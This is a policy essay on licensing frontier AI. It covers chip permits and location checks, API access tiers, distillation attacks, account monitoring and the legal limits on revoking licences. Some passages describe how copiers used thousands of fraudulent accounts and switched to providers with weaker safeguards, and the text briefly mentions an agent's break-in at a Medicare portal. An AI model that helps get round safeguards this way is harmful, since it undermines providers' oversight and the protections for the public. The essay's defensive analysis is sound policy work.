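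An automatic location check could reveal a smuggled chip sooner. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. The reply time limits how far away the chip can be, since signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip that was supposed to be in Singapore were in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, signals from a server in Singapore would need at least 26 milliseconds to travel there and back. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an owner who extracted the key could put it in a different chip and keep that one in Singapore. A location check also cannot show who is renting a chip that has never moved.

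### Chips that stop without a permit

Chip makers could go further and design chips that work only with a renewable digital permit. O'Gara and colleagues call this "offline licensing". It would work as follows:

1. The regulator issues a file that names one chip and allows it a set amount of work. It signs the file with a secret cryptographic key.
2. The chip checks the signature and starts work.
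3. A meter inside the chip counts its operations, running time or another measure of use.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until its owner loads a new permit.

A month's allowance for the chip in the example would be about 10^21 operations. A smuggled chip would therefore stop being useful within about a month of heavy use, whereas an ordinary export licence has no effect on a chip that has disappeared.

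Simple fraud is easy to prevent. The signature exposes a forged permit, a serial number stops the owner from using the same permit twice, and the chip's identity number stops the owner from using the permit on other chips. Physical attacks are much harder to stop, because the owner has the chip and can spend months working on it in a laboratory. An attacker might falsify the meter, bypass the part that slows the chip down, or interfere with its power supply.

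*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing the chip in an enclosure with a second processor that enforces the rules. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The second processor could also stop the chip from working unless the owner installed an update about every three months.

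Parts of this technology already exist. Many computers will not start if their basic software is unauthorised, and Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock. But protecting a chip from tampering by a government laboratory is much harder than protecting it from an ordinary customer. In 2025 O'Gara and colleagues called research on permits for AI chips nascent, and Petrie and colleagues expected early versions to compromise on security. Chips already in data centres would also keep working without permits for years. A regulator could fund trials now, but it should not make current licences depend on this technology.

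The main objection to permits is that they would let someone remotely switch off other people's computers. A regulator could abuse this power, and attackers who blocked the delivery of new permits could shut down computers at hospitals and banks as well as at AI developers. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers. Foreign customers might also refuse to buy chips that the American government could disable, and buy Chinese chips without such controls instead.

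Petrie and colleagues would make the design public and could require several countries to agree before anyone changed the rules. They also consider guaranteeing that certain kinds of work could never be blocked. Slowing a chip instead of stopping it would reduce the damage from a mistake. These measures make abuse less likely, but customers would still have to trust whoever issued the permits.

### Foreign and private data centres

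Google and Meta train models in data centres they own, so no separate provider can check the developer's identity, report its work or cut off its access. A condition that applied only to companies renting out chips would miss them. The licence should therefore cover anyone who operates more than a set number of AI chips, including for their own use. The regulator could check the operator's reports against the chip maker's sales records and the electricity company's meter readings, and send inspectors to count the machines.

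The United States would probably have to pass a new law to do this. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) found that existing powers could help the government track AI hardware, but that a robust system for tracking and licensing both hardware and models would almost certainly require legislation. Export law is a poor substitute because it applies when technology goes abroad, not when an American developer uses its own chips at home.

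The domestic gap can also help foreign companies. A CBS News investigation found that Chinese-owned firms in the United States had acquired advanced Nvidia chips and that some then leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). The November rule covers such exports, but officials may not know to look for them if nobody has to report where chips are in the country.

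Foreign data centres are harder still to govern. The United States can influence them only while they need American technology, so it has little influence over a Chinese data centre that uses Chinese chips. Britain has even less influence, because a British compute licence would bind only machines in Britain, and the largest developers mostly use machines elsewhere. A country could require any developer that wants to serve its public to use only data centres that meet agreed reporting rules, wherever they are. A developer that moved to a less cooperative country would then risk losing those customers, but the requirement would not affect a developer that did not want them.

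## Which conditions could govern access through an API?

A company that serves its own model through an API can read every question and answer, unless it has agreed not to, while a company that rents out chips usually cannot tell what its customers' models are doing. Conditions on API access can therefore be much narrower than conditions on computing power. They can stop one customer, or block one subject for most customers, without affecting anyone else.

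### What the provider controls

The provider of a hosted model can limit how many requests each account makes, turn features such as web browsing on or off, log exchanges, and choose which version of the model answers. It can also give customers of the same model different safeguards. OpenAI says that approved customers in Daybreak, its cyber security programme, can turn on a setting that makes a model refuse fewer requests.

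The provider can also set rules for cloud companies that offer its model. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the same data rules to the company's strongest models whether customers use them on its own platform or on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's.

But these controls apply to accounts, and one person can open hundreds of accounts or share a single account with hundreds of others.

### License the provider or the user?

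Like existing AI laws, the AI Kill Switch Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would put duties on companies. Either the provider or the government could identify risky accounts for suspension. The risk could be a serious incident or a breach of the provider's own terms of service, and the latter is a very low bar for government involvement.

A government could instead license each user, as it licenses drivers. The main advantage is that a user's licence would apply with every provider. At present, someone banned by one provider can sign up with another. A licensed user would also have more to lose, and could challenge an official's decision in court more easily than a company's.

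The drawback is the number of people officials would have to check. Hosted models have hundreds of millions of users, nearly all of whom want help with things like emails, homework or code. Checking them all would create a register of who may use a general tool for reading and writing. Serious offenders could avoid the register by running a downloaded model.

A better arrangement would put the general duty on providers and license only the few users who need a model's dangerous abilities. American laboratories must already register with the government before holding certain dangerous pathogens, and the FBI checks the people who handle them. If AI providers accepted a similar permit, a virologist could prove her credentials once instead of separately to each company.

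### Identity checks for higher-risk abilities

Providers already check some users' identities. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and organisations for their registration number as well. A contractor stores the images, and TechRadar reported that some users worried about how their data would be handled. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals need a government ID check and a physical security key to access OpenAI's cyber programme.

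The security of an API key matters because criminals steal accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report covering December 2025 to August 2026, describes attackers who stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Checking the identity of the key's real owner would not have stopped them.

A licence should require identity checks only for access to abilities that could cause serious harm, because each check creates a record that someone could steal. The regulator could test compliance by trying to open accounts with false documents.

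### Access tiers

OpenAI's Daybreak programme shows how a provider can match access to the applicant. The table summarises its rules in late November 2026.

| Level | Who can get it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | Nothing; normal safeguards apply |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved adults, companies and governments | Fewer refusals on some models, but generally not the newest |
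| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and access to a specialised cyber model |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with a separate approval | Access to the most advanced cyber model |

In April, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) said that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that Anthropic was giving only about 40 organisations access to its Mythos Preview, while OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Wider access helps more defenders but gives attackers more accounts to steal.

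Access tiers are especially useful in biology, where a filter often cannot distinguish beneficial research from harmful research. Anthropic's classifier blocked requests about making a known virus more dangerous, but by design it let through most of the work in two projects on venoms and toxins, which could produce either painkillers or poisons. Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users.

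That conclusion is reasonable, but an identity check alone would not have settled these cases. Several of the people involved seem to have been real scientists at real institutions, and confirming who they were would not have shown what their work might be used for. Approval should therefore cover a named project at a named institution, and the provider should check from time to time that the use still matches the approved project.

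Anthropic has proposed that anyone with access to a less restricted model should have to maintain security that matches the damage a thief could do with it.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers, can copy much of that model's ability without anyone stealing its weights. It is legitimate when a developer uses it on its own models, but American developers forbid competitors from distilling their models.

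In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with the company's model, Claude. By September, Anthropic had reported further copying by seven developers and given totals for five of them.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
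| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Anthropic competes with all these companies, so it has an interest in accusing them. But three US government agencies made similar accusations that month in a joint advisory (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), which names six companies and describes copying from OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models as well as Anthropic's.

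Limits on each account do little to stop this copying. According to Lawfare, Anthropic told American lawmakers that people linked to Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is an average of about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. A limit low enough to stop the copying would make the service useless to many honest customers. The provider has to look for similarities between accounts, such as a shared payment method or nearly identical requests.

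Copying a model by training another on its answers weakens every other licence condition, because the new model does not inherit the original's safeguards. If the new model's developer publishes its weights, nobody can withdraw it. Anthropic found in its own research that a copy can help people gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the answers used to train it contain little about those subjects.

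Safeguards at one company can also lead copiers to target another. Zhipu tried to copy the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because of the model's safeguards. It then switched to an older Claude model and to the best model of another American developer, whose safeguards Zhipu's staff considered weaker. A condition that applied to every provider would leave copiers with fewer alternatives. Providers should also have to warn each other, because an attacker who spreads requests over several companies may look harmless to each one.

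### Suspending accounts and patterns of use

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), compared with 690,000 in the same period a year earlier (Anthropic, 2025). Many of the 11.4 million were probably fake. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and replaced each one that Anthropic banned.

A large number of bans is poor evidence that a provider has stopped anyone. In May 2026 Anthropic banned a platform that was secretly giving life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company offers no service. The operator was back within days. A licence should require the provider to measure how long a banned group takes to return, rather than how many accounts it loses.

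The provider may also need to suspend access because of a pattern of use that no single conversation would reveal. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and detecting that the studio was deceiving its users required comparing many of them.

Suspending a whole group of users can easily cut off people who did nothing wrong. For instance, students at one university may share a network and send similar questions about the same assignment. A provider should find more than one shared feature before it suspends a whole group.

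### Logs that last long enough

A provider that deletes each conversation immediately can still block a dangerous request, but it cannot investigate afterwards. Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept logs of its strongest models' conversations for at least 30 days by default, even for business customers that had previously arranged for it to keep nothing.

Thirty days may be too short a time to keep logs. OpenAI's security team took up to 54 days to record its own agent's break-in at the Medicare portal. If a customer had carried out a similar attack, logs kept for only 30 days might have been deleted before anyone looked for them. A reasonable condition would require the provider to keep full conversations with reduced-safeguard models for perhaps 90 days, and only account details and request times for longer.

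Customers dislike even the shorter period, because their conversations can contain patients' records or trade secrets. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, complaints led Anthropic to announce an alternative on 1 September. It lets a business keep the logs in its own cloud storage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that if automated monitoring flags something, the alert goes to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads it.

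OpenAI has a similar system. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that the system sends OpenAI a narrow warning signal without revealing the conversation that triggered it.

Both systems protect honest businesses well. Anthropic's version is less suitable if the customer is the suspect, because the alert could warn an offender who also controls the evidence. The provider could keep a short mathematical fingerprint of each log, which would show any later change without revealing the contents. The provider should also receive serious alerts itself, and the licence should treat missing logs as grounds for suspension. A regulator with good reason could then demand the original conversation through a formal procedure.

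### Terms for resellers

A reseller buys access to a model and sells it on, often alongside models from other companies. This can be a legitimate business, but some resellers remove the information that identifies their users, so the provider sees one large customer instead of thousands of small ones.

An API licence could make providers put four terms in every resale contract:

- The reseller must check its customers to the same standard as the provider.
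- It must attach a code to each request that stays the same for each customer but does not reveal the customer's name.
- It must cut off a customer within a set time when the provider reports a serious breach.
- It must impose the same terms on anyone who resells the service further.

The code matters most because it lets the provider stop one offender without suspending all of the reseller's customers, which makes the provider more likely to act. OpenAI forbids resale of its most sensitive cyber tools.

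These terms bind only resellers that sign a contract and intend to keep it. Grey-market resellers, who use false identities and stolen payment cards, already ignore stricter rules. Anthropic reported that the Chinese developer MiniMax had set up a resale service through a shell company that did not mention its owner. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, probably so that MiniMax could collect the models' answers. Providers can find such services by buying from them and tracing which accounts the requests come from.

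Regional rules have gaps too. Anthropic refuses to serve Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. But OpenAI and Google confirmed that they serve the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Taiwanese news page 蕃新聞 in *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). A common licence condition could settle whether access depends on a customer's location or its owner's nationality.

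### Why most alarms are false

All of this monitoring depends on software that picks out suspicious accounts. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, and one in 10,000 belongs to someone seriously trying to cause harm. The software catches 99 per cent of these accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. These figures are invented, and such accuracy would be very good.

| Group | Accounts | Flagged |
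|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 1,000 | 990 |
| Everyone else | 9,999,000 | 99,990 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 100,980 |

The chance that a flagged account belongs to an offender is

990 ÷ 100,980 ≈ 0.0098

or just under 1 per cent. About 99 of every 100 flagged accounts are innocent, because there are so many more innocent accounts to make mistakes about. If the provider suspended every flagged account automatically, it would cut off almost 100,000 innocent customers to stop 990 offenders.

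Human reviewers could correct most of these mistakes. At 15 minutes per account, the review would take about 25,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 15 employees. A large developer could easily afford that. But those employees would read the private conversations of nearly 100,000 people who had done nothing wrong, and the provider would have to repeat the review regularly.

A flagged account is more likely to belong to an offender if the provider first narrows the group of accounts it checks. The American agencies recommend looking for new accounts that immediately use the maximum they are allowed. If one in 100 of those accounts belonged to an offender, half of the accounts flagged by the same software would be offenders' accounts. That share is probably still too low for an automatic ban, but it is high enough to justify asking for identification.

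A second automated check helps less than it might seem, because it tends to flag the same people as the first. If a vaccine researcher asks about dangerous viruses every day, any software that monitors biology questions will flag her, however many times the provider runs it.

### Matching the response to the evidence

A provider can use mild, reversible responses while its evidence is weak. When Fable 5's safeguards detect a risky question, an older model can answer instead. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in under 5 per cent of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. If the alarm is false, the customer gets a worse answer, whereas a suspension could stop a business from working. A licence could allow automatic switching but require a second warning sign before an identity check and a human decision before suspension. In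 an emergency the provider could suspend first, as long as someone reviewed the case within a day.

The American agencies also advise developers to "subtly alter" their answers to suspected copiers. This could work well against a real copying campaign, but it is a bad response to weak evidence, because an innocent customer would get worse answers without knowing it and so could not complain. A licence should allow secret changes only when the evidence is strong, and should require the provider to report them to the regulator.

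Appeals show that many users are wrongly banned. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans, or almost 11 per cent of those appealed. In the second half of 2025, it received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, or about 3 per cent. The company may have made more mistakes or become better at correcting them. Neither percentage shows how many bans were wrong overall, because fraudsters seldom appeal and some innocent users give up. A regulator could estimate the overall rate by having independent reviewers examine a random sample of bans.

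Vetted users can also lose access wrongly. OpenAI admitted that a technical fault in its verification process had led it to remove some individuals from Daybreak Blue. It apologised but made them apply again, without promising to readmit them. If someone fails verification, OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule the decision or explain the checks behind it. Some secrecy about the checks stops fraudsters from learning how to pass them, but a licence should still require review by a person who can change the result. When the provider has made the mistake, it should restore access immediately.

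Legitimate researchers can also be excluded before they have done anything suspicious. Daybreak is unavailable in some countries, and individuals cannot apply for its Red level. Anthropic has tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups because fraudsters exploited them most, but students and small laboratories depend on those routes. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", a test that a large company can pass more easily than someone working alone. Since OpenAI sells its own security products, it may have to decide whether a competitor gets its best tools.

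An API licence should require providers to publish their criteria for granting access, answer applications by a deadline, and let a university or professional body vouch for applicants without a large employer. Providers should also report how many applicants they refuse, by country and size of organisation, so that the regulator can see whether the checks are keeping out criminals or mostly small laboratories.

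## What legal limits and risks of abuse come with the power to revoke?

A regulator that can shut down an AI company's main product could threaten to do so to win concessions unrelated to safety. American law limits such powers in several ways, and a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested some of those limits in 2026. The Pentagon was acting as a customer, not a licensing regulator, but it used a similar power to exclude Anthropic.

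### The Pentagon labels Anthropic a risk

American military and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (previously Secretary of Defense), required AI contracts to allow any lawful use. On 24 February, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he gave Anthropic three days to agree or be designated a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. As an alternative, he suggested declaring Anthropic essential to national security and forcing it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

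Anthropic publicly refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

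| | District court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocks the measures | 8 April: refuses to block the designation |
| Main decision | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

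The Pentagon's best argument is that armed forces must be able to rely on their software in a war. The appeals court's majority held that officials reasonably feared Anthropic might redesign Claude so that it would not perform authorised tasks, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, similarly argues that the California decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates by reserving control over lawful military uses.

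The California judge, Rita Lin, found that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it. She noted that the Pentagon tested each model before using it and accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The day after the designation became final, the official who had written the risk assessment told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government also conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on unrelated business with contractors. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

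The two rulings are easier to reconcile than they look because they apply different laws. AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* made the same point about the courts' first rulings. A law that covers only an "adversary" protects a company much more than one that covers "any person". But the evidence of retaliation is strong, since it is hard to explain why officials would want a contract with a company they really expected to sabotage them.

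After the August ruling, a Pentagon official said that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The designation under the second law was still in force. The appeals case was continuing in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

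A licensing regulator would have even more influence over a developer than the Pentagon had over Anthropic. The Pentagon could threaten Anthropic's government work and its business with contractors, while a regulator could stop the company from serving anyone.

### Notice before a suspension

The US Constitution requires "due process" before the government takes away someone's liberty or property, and courts generally treat a licence someone needs for work as property. Courts decide how much procedure the government owes by weighing the holder's interest, the risk of a mistake and the government's reasons for acting quickly.

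The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how notice can prevent a mistake. The Pentagon warned in a four-page risk assessment that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic could not do either, because it has no access to a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. Officials repeated the warning in court on 17 March and had dropped it by 24 March. If they had sent Anthropic the assessment first, the company could have corrected them within days.

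The argument for acting before giving notice or a hearing is that a dangerous model could do serious harm during the delay. Courts accept this in a real emergency. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court held that New York could suspend a racehorse trainer before a hearing but had to offer a prompt one afterwards. Lin accepted that urgency can justify postponing notice, but found no such urgency in Anthropic's case.

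The appeals court in Washington has been less consistent. In August 2026 it ruled that the government should have shown Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, the unclassified evidence before listing it as a Chinese military company. Five weeks later, a panel of the same court upheld the Pentagon's immediate exclusion of Anthropic. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, arguing that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

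An AI regulator could therefore probably suspend a model immediately if it identified a specific danger and held a hearing soon afterwards. The danger would not justify revoking the licence without a hearing, because the suspension would already have stopped it.

### Is a model protected speech?

Anthropic's claim in California concerned public statements by the company and its chief executive. A separate question is whether the First Amendment also protects a model or its answers. If it does, a company could argue that a licence is a "prior restraint", a rule that stops speech before it happens. Courts presume such rules are unconstitutional.

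The best precedent for developers also involved export licences. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and the government required a licence. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the requirement was a prior restraint, partly because officials had almost unlimited discretion. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again. Developers can also argue that they choose how a model answers, much as an editor chooses what to print, and that users have a right to receive information.

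The government can answer that a model does things as well as expressing ideas. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld a judge's ban on distributing it because the ban targeted what the program did. People cannot read ideas in a list of model weights, and an agent that breaks into a computer is acting, not expressing an idea. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death, was not prepared at that stage to treat a Character.AI chatbot's output as speech.

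The Supreme Court has not settled the question, and the answer will probably depend on the condition. A ban on discussing a subject is much more vulnerable to legal challenge than a duty to protect weights from theft or rehearse a shutdown, which has little to do with a model's output. The sample safeguard condition above, for example, could make a developer block harmless questions about cyber security along with dangerous ones. The regulator would have to explain why a narrower block would not work.

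A ban on publishing weights is closest to Bernstein's case, because researchers share weights to study and build on each other's work. Reporting duties can also raise a free speech problem if they require opinions. In 2024 an appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech. A duty to report that a model escaped its test environment is legally safer, because it requires only facts.

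### Fines and juries

The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in many civil cases. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose fines for securities fraud through in-house proceedings. Such fines are meant to punish, and securities fraud closely resembles the fraud that juries have traditionally judged.

Phone companies then used the same argument against the FCC. In 2024 the agency had fined AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and Sprint a total of about $196 million over their handling of customers' location data. The companies paid and went to court. One appeals court cancelled AT&T's fine, while two others upheld the rest.

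On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court sided with the FCC, 8 to 1. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the fines were lawful because they were not binding. A company can refuse to pay, and the Justice Department must then sue and persuade a jury, which does not have to defer to the FCC's findings. The companies had argued that this choice was unfair, because few businesses want to defy their regulator and wait for a lawsuit that may never come. The Court replied that criminal defendants face harder choices when deciding whether to plead guilty.

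Congress could copy this procedure for AI, but doing so would weaken fines. The Justice Department might decline to sue or take years to do so (it has up to five in FCC cases). The regulator would also find it harder to increase penalties in steps. The FCC won partly because it cannot hold an unpaid fine against a company in other proceedings. An AI law that suspended a licence after three unpaid fines might therefore fail, although the regulator could try to prove the three underlying breaches.

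The sample condition's penalty, which takes all of a model's revenue until the developer complies, would probably count as a punishment and need a jury too. A suspension is less likely to need one, because it is meant to stop a danger rather than collect money. This is another reason for an American regulator to rely on narrow restrictions instead of fines.

### Does Congress have to act first?

An agency can impose a sanction only if a law authorises it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide questions of vast economic and political importance. Whether to license every frontier model would almost certainly be such a question.

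The best argument for using existing law is that Congress wrote national security powers broadly because it could not predict every threat. Export law allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and courts are reluctant to overrule officials on security. When the Washington appeals court refused to suspend Anthropic's designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the risk of judges managing the military's access to AI during a war.

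That argument supports a temporary order about a specific threat better than it supports a permanent system. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that an emergency law allowing the president to regulate imports did not let him impose tariffs, so an appeal to national security does not always succeed. No court has ruled on the government's use of export law against Anthropic in June, because the government lifted the controls first. A regulator that relied on old laws could spend years defending its powers, and might lose them when it needed them. Congress would do better to give an agency specific powers and define when it can use them.

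### Demands that have nothing to do with safety

Officials can misuse a licensing power without revoking a licence. In September 2025 Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, criticised remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel and said that broadcasters could deal with the matter "the easy way or the hard way". He said stations could be fined or lose their licences. ABC took Kimmel's show off the air that day and restored it within a week. Carr later denied having threatened anyone's licence, but broadcasters had good reason to take his remarks seriously.

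Courts can stop some of this pressure. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the National Rifle Association sue a former New York financial regulator for allegedly pressing insurers to stop working with the gun-rights group. But the insurers had given in years earlier. A company that depends on its regulator may well prefer to concede quietly rather than sue, in which case no court reviews the demand.

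AI developers would face similar pressure, since a government might want a model to treat the president more kindly, or might want military access on its own terms. Vague rules make such demands easier to hide. If a licence required only that a model be "safe", officials could approve one company's model and delay another's with little explanation.

Secret criteria have the same effect. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the Commerce Department could have answered suspicions of retaliation in June by publishing what the threat was, how to end it and whether other models had the same weakness. Secrecy can therefore also hurt an honest regulator, which cannot show that it treated companies equally.

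### Who benefits from expensive rules?

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had criticised Dario Amodei's November plan for frontier AI as regulatory capture. Amodei heads a leading developer, which could more easily afford to comply than a new competitor.

A fixed compliance cost burdens small developers more than large ones. Suppose that complying with a licence costs any developer $10 million a year. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic earns that in less than an hour and a half. A startup that earns $20 million a year would spend half of its revenue on compliance. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, supports licensing but warns that overly complex rules could lock in the dominance of a few powerful companies.

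In the United States, for example, the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge from 1938. In the next 40 years it did not let a single new company join the major national airlines. Congress then ended these controls but kept the FAA's separate safety certificates. Like those certificates, an AI licence should test for safety, and it should never require a newcomer to prove that the market needs another developer.

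Supporters of licensing also reply that high thresholds, like those in Anthropic's framework, would exempt startups. This largely answers the objection about cost, but not the one about capture, because a regulator that supervises only five companies may come to depend on them for information and staff. High thresholds could also miss a small company that trains a dangerous model cheaply.

Independent auditors would give the regulator another source of information, provided the developers do not choose and pay them. If the regulator published its decisions, a rejected applicant could compare its treatment with a larger rival's. The regulator could remove trade secrets and details of attacks from those decisions and still explain which condition a company had failed to meet, and on what evidence.

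Sacks's criticism is therefore a good reason to examine who pays for each rule, but it does not show that licensing is wrong, because a developer can benefit from a rule that also makes its models safer. The most suspicious rules would be those that are expensive for newcomers but barely reduce danger, such as long application forms or a minimum number of compliance staff.

### Safeguards, and how much they delay an urgent order

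Most safeguards against abuse can operate after an order takes effect, so they need not delay it.

| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | Delay to an urgent order |
|---|---|---|
| Written findings | Officials inventing reasons later | An hour or two for a summary |
| Time limit | A temporary order becoming permanent | None |
| Hearing before the order | Factual mistakes | Days or weeks |
| Fast appeal after the order | A mistaken order lasting for months | None, if the order stays in force |
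| Court approval before the order | Orders with no legal basis | Hours to weeks |
| Report to the legislature | Repeated favouritism | None, if the report can follow the order |

Written findings are useful only if officials have to be specific. Before designating Anthropic under the law at issue in California, Hegseth had to determine in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. He stated this conclusion without discussing any alternatives. The law also required him to tell congressional committees which alternatives he had considered, but he sent them six identical notices that left this out, and Congress did not ask for more. Lin later counted these omissions among her reasons for ruling against him, so the requirements had some value even though Congress had not enforced them.

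Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract with Anthropic, also wrote the risk assessment, which Pentagon rules assigned to the under secretary for intelligence. An AI law should similarly bar anyone who buys a developer's models or negotiates with it from deciding whether to suspend its licence.

Court review is the strongest of these protections but can be slow. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. Lin blocked the Pentagon's measures 17 days later, but the Washington appeals court took 200 days to decide, even on an expedited schedule. The NTSB has 60 days to decide an appeal against an emergency FAA order. A court that defers heavily to the government on national security may give a company little protection even if it rules quickly.

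A time limit helps with this delay, because the order ends unless officials justify it again. The Pentagon's designation had no end date. Officials can defeat a time limit by renewing the order automatically, so each renewal should require new evidence and a decision by someone who did not issue the original order.

Requiring a judge to approve every order in advance would better protect developers, but it could delay action by crucial hours if a model was already attacking other computers. American intelligence law has a compromise for emergencies. The government can begin some wiretaps without a court order, but it must apply for one within seven days. An AI regulator could similarly suspend a model at once and then have seven days to ask a court to confirm the suspension. If it did not apply in time, or the judge refused, the developer could put the model back into service.
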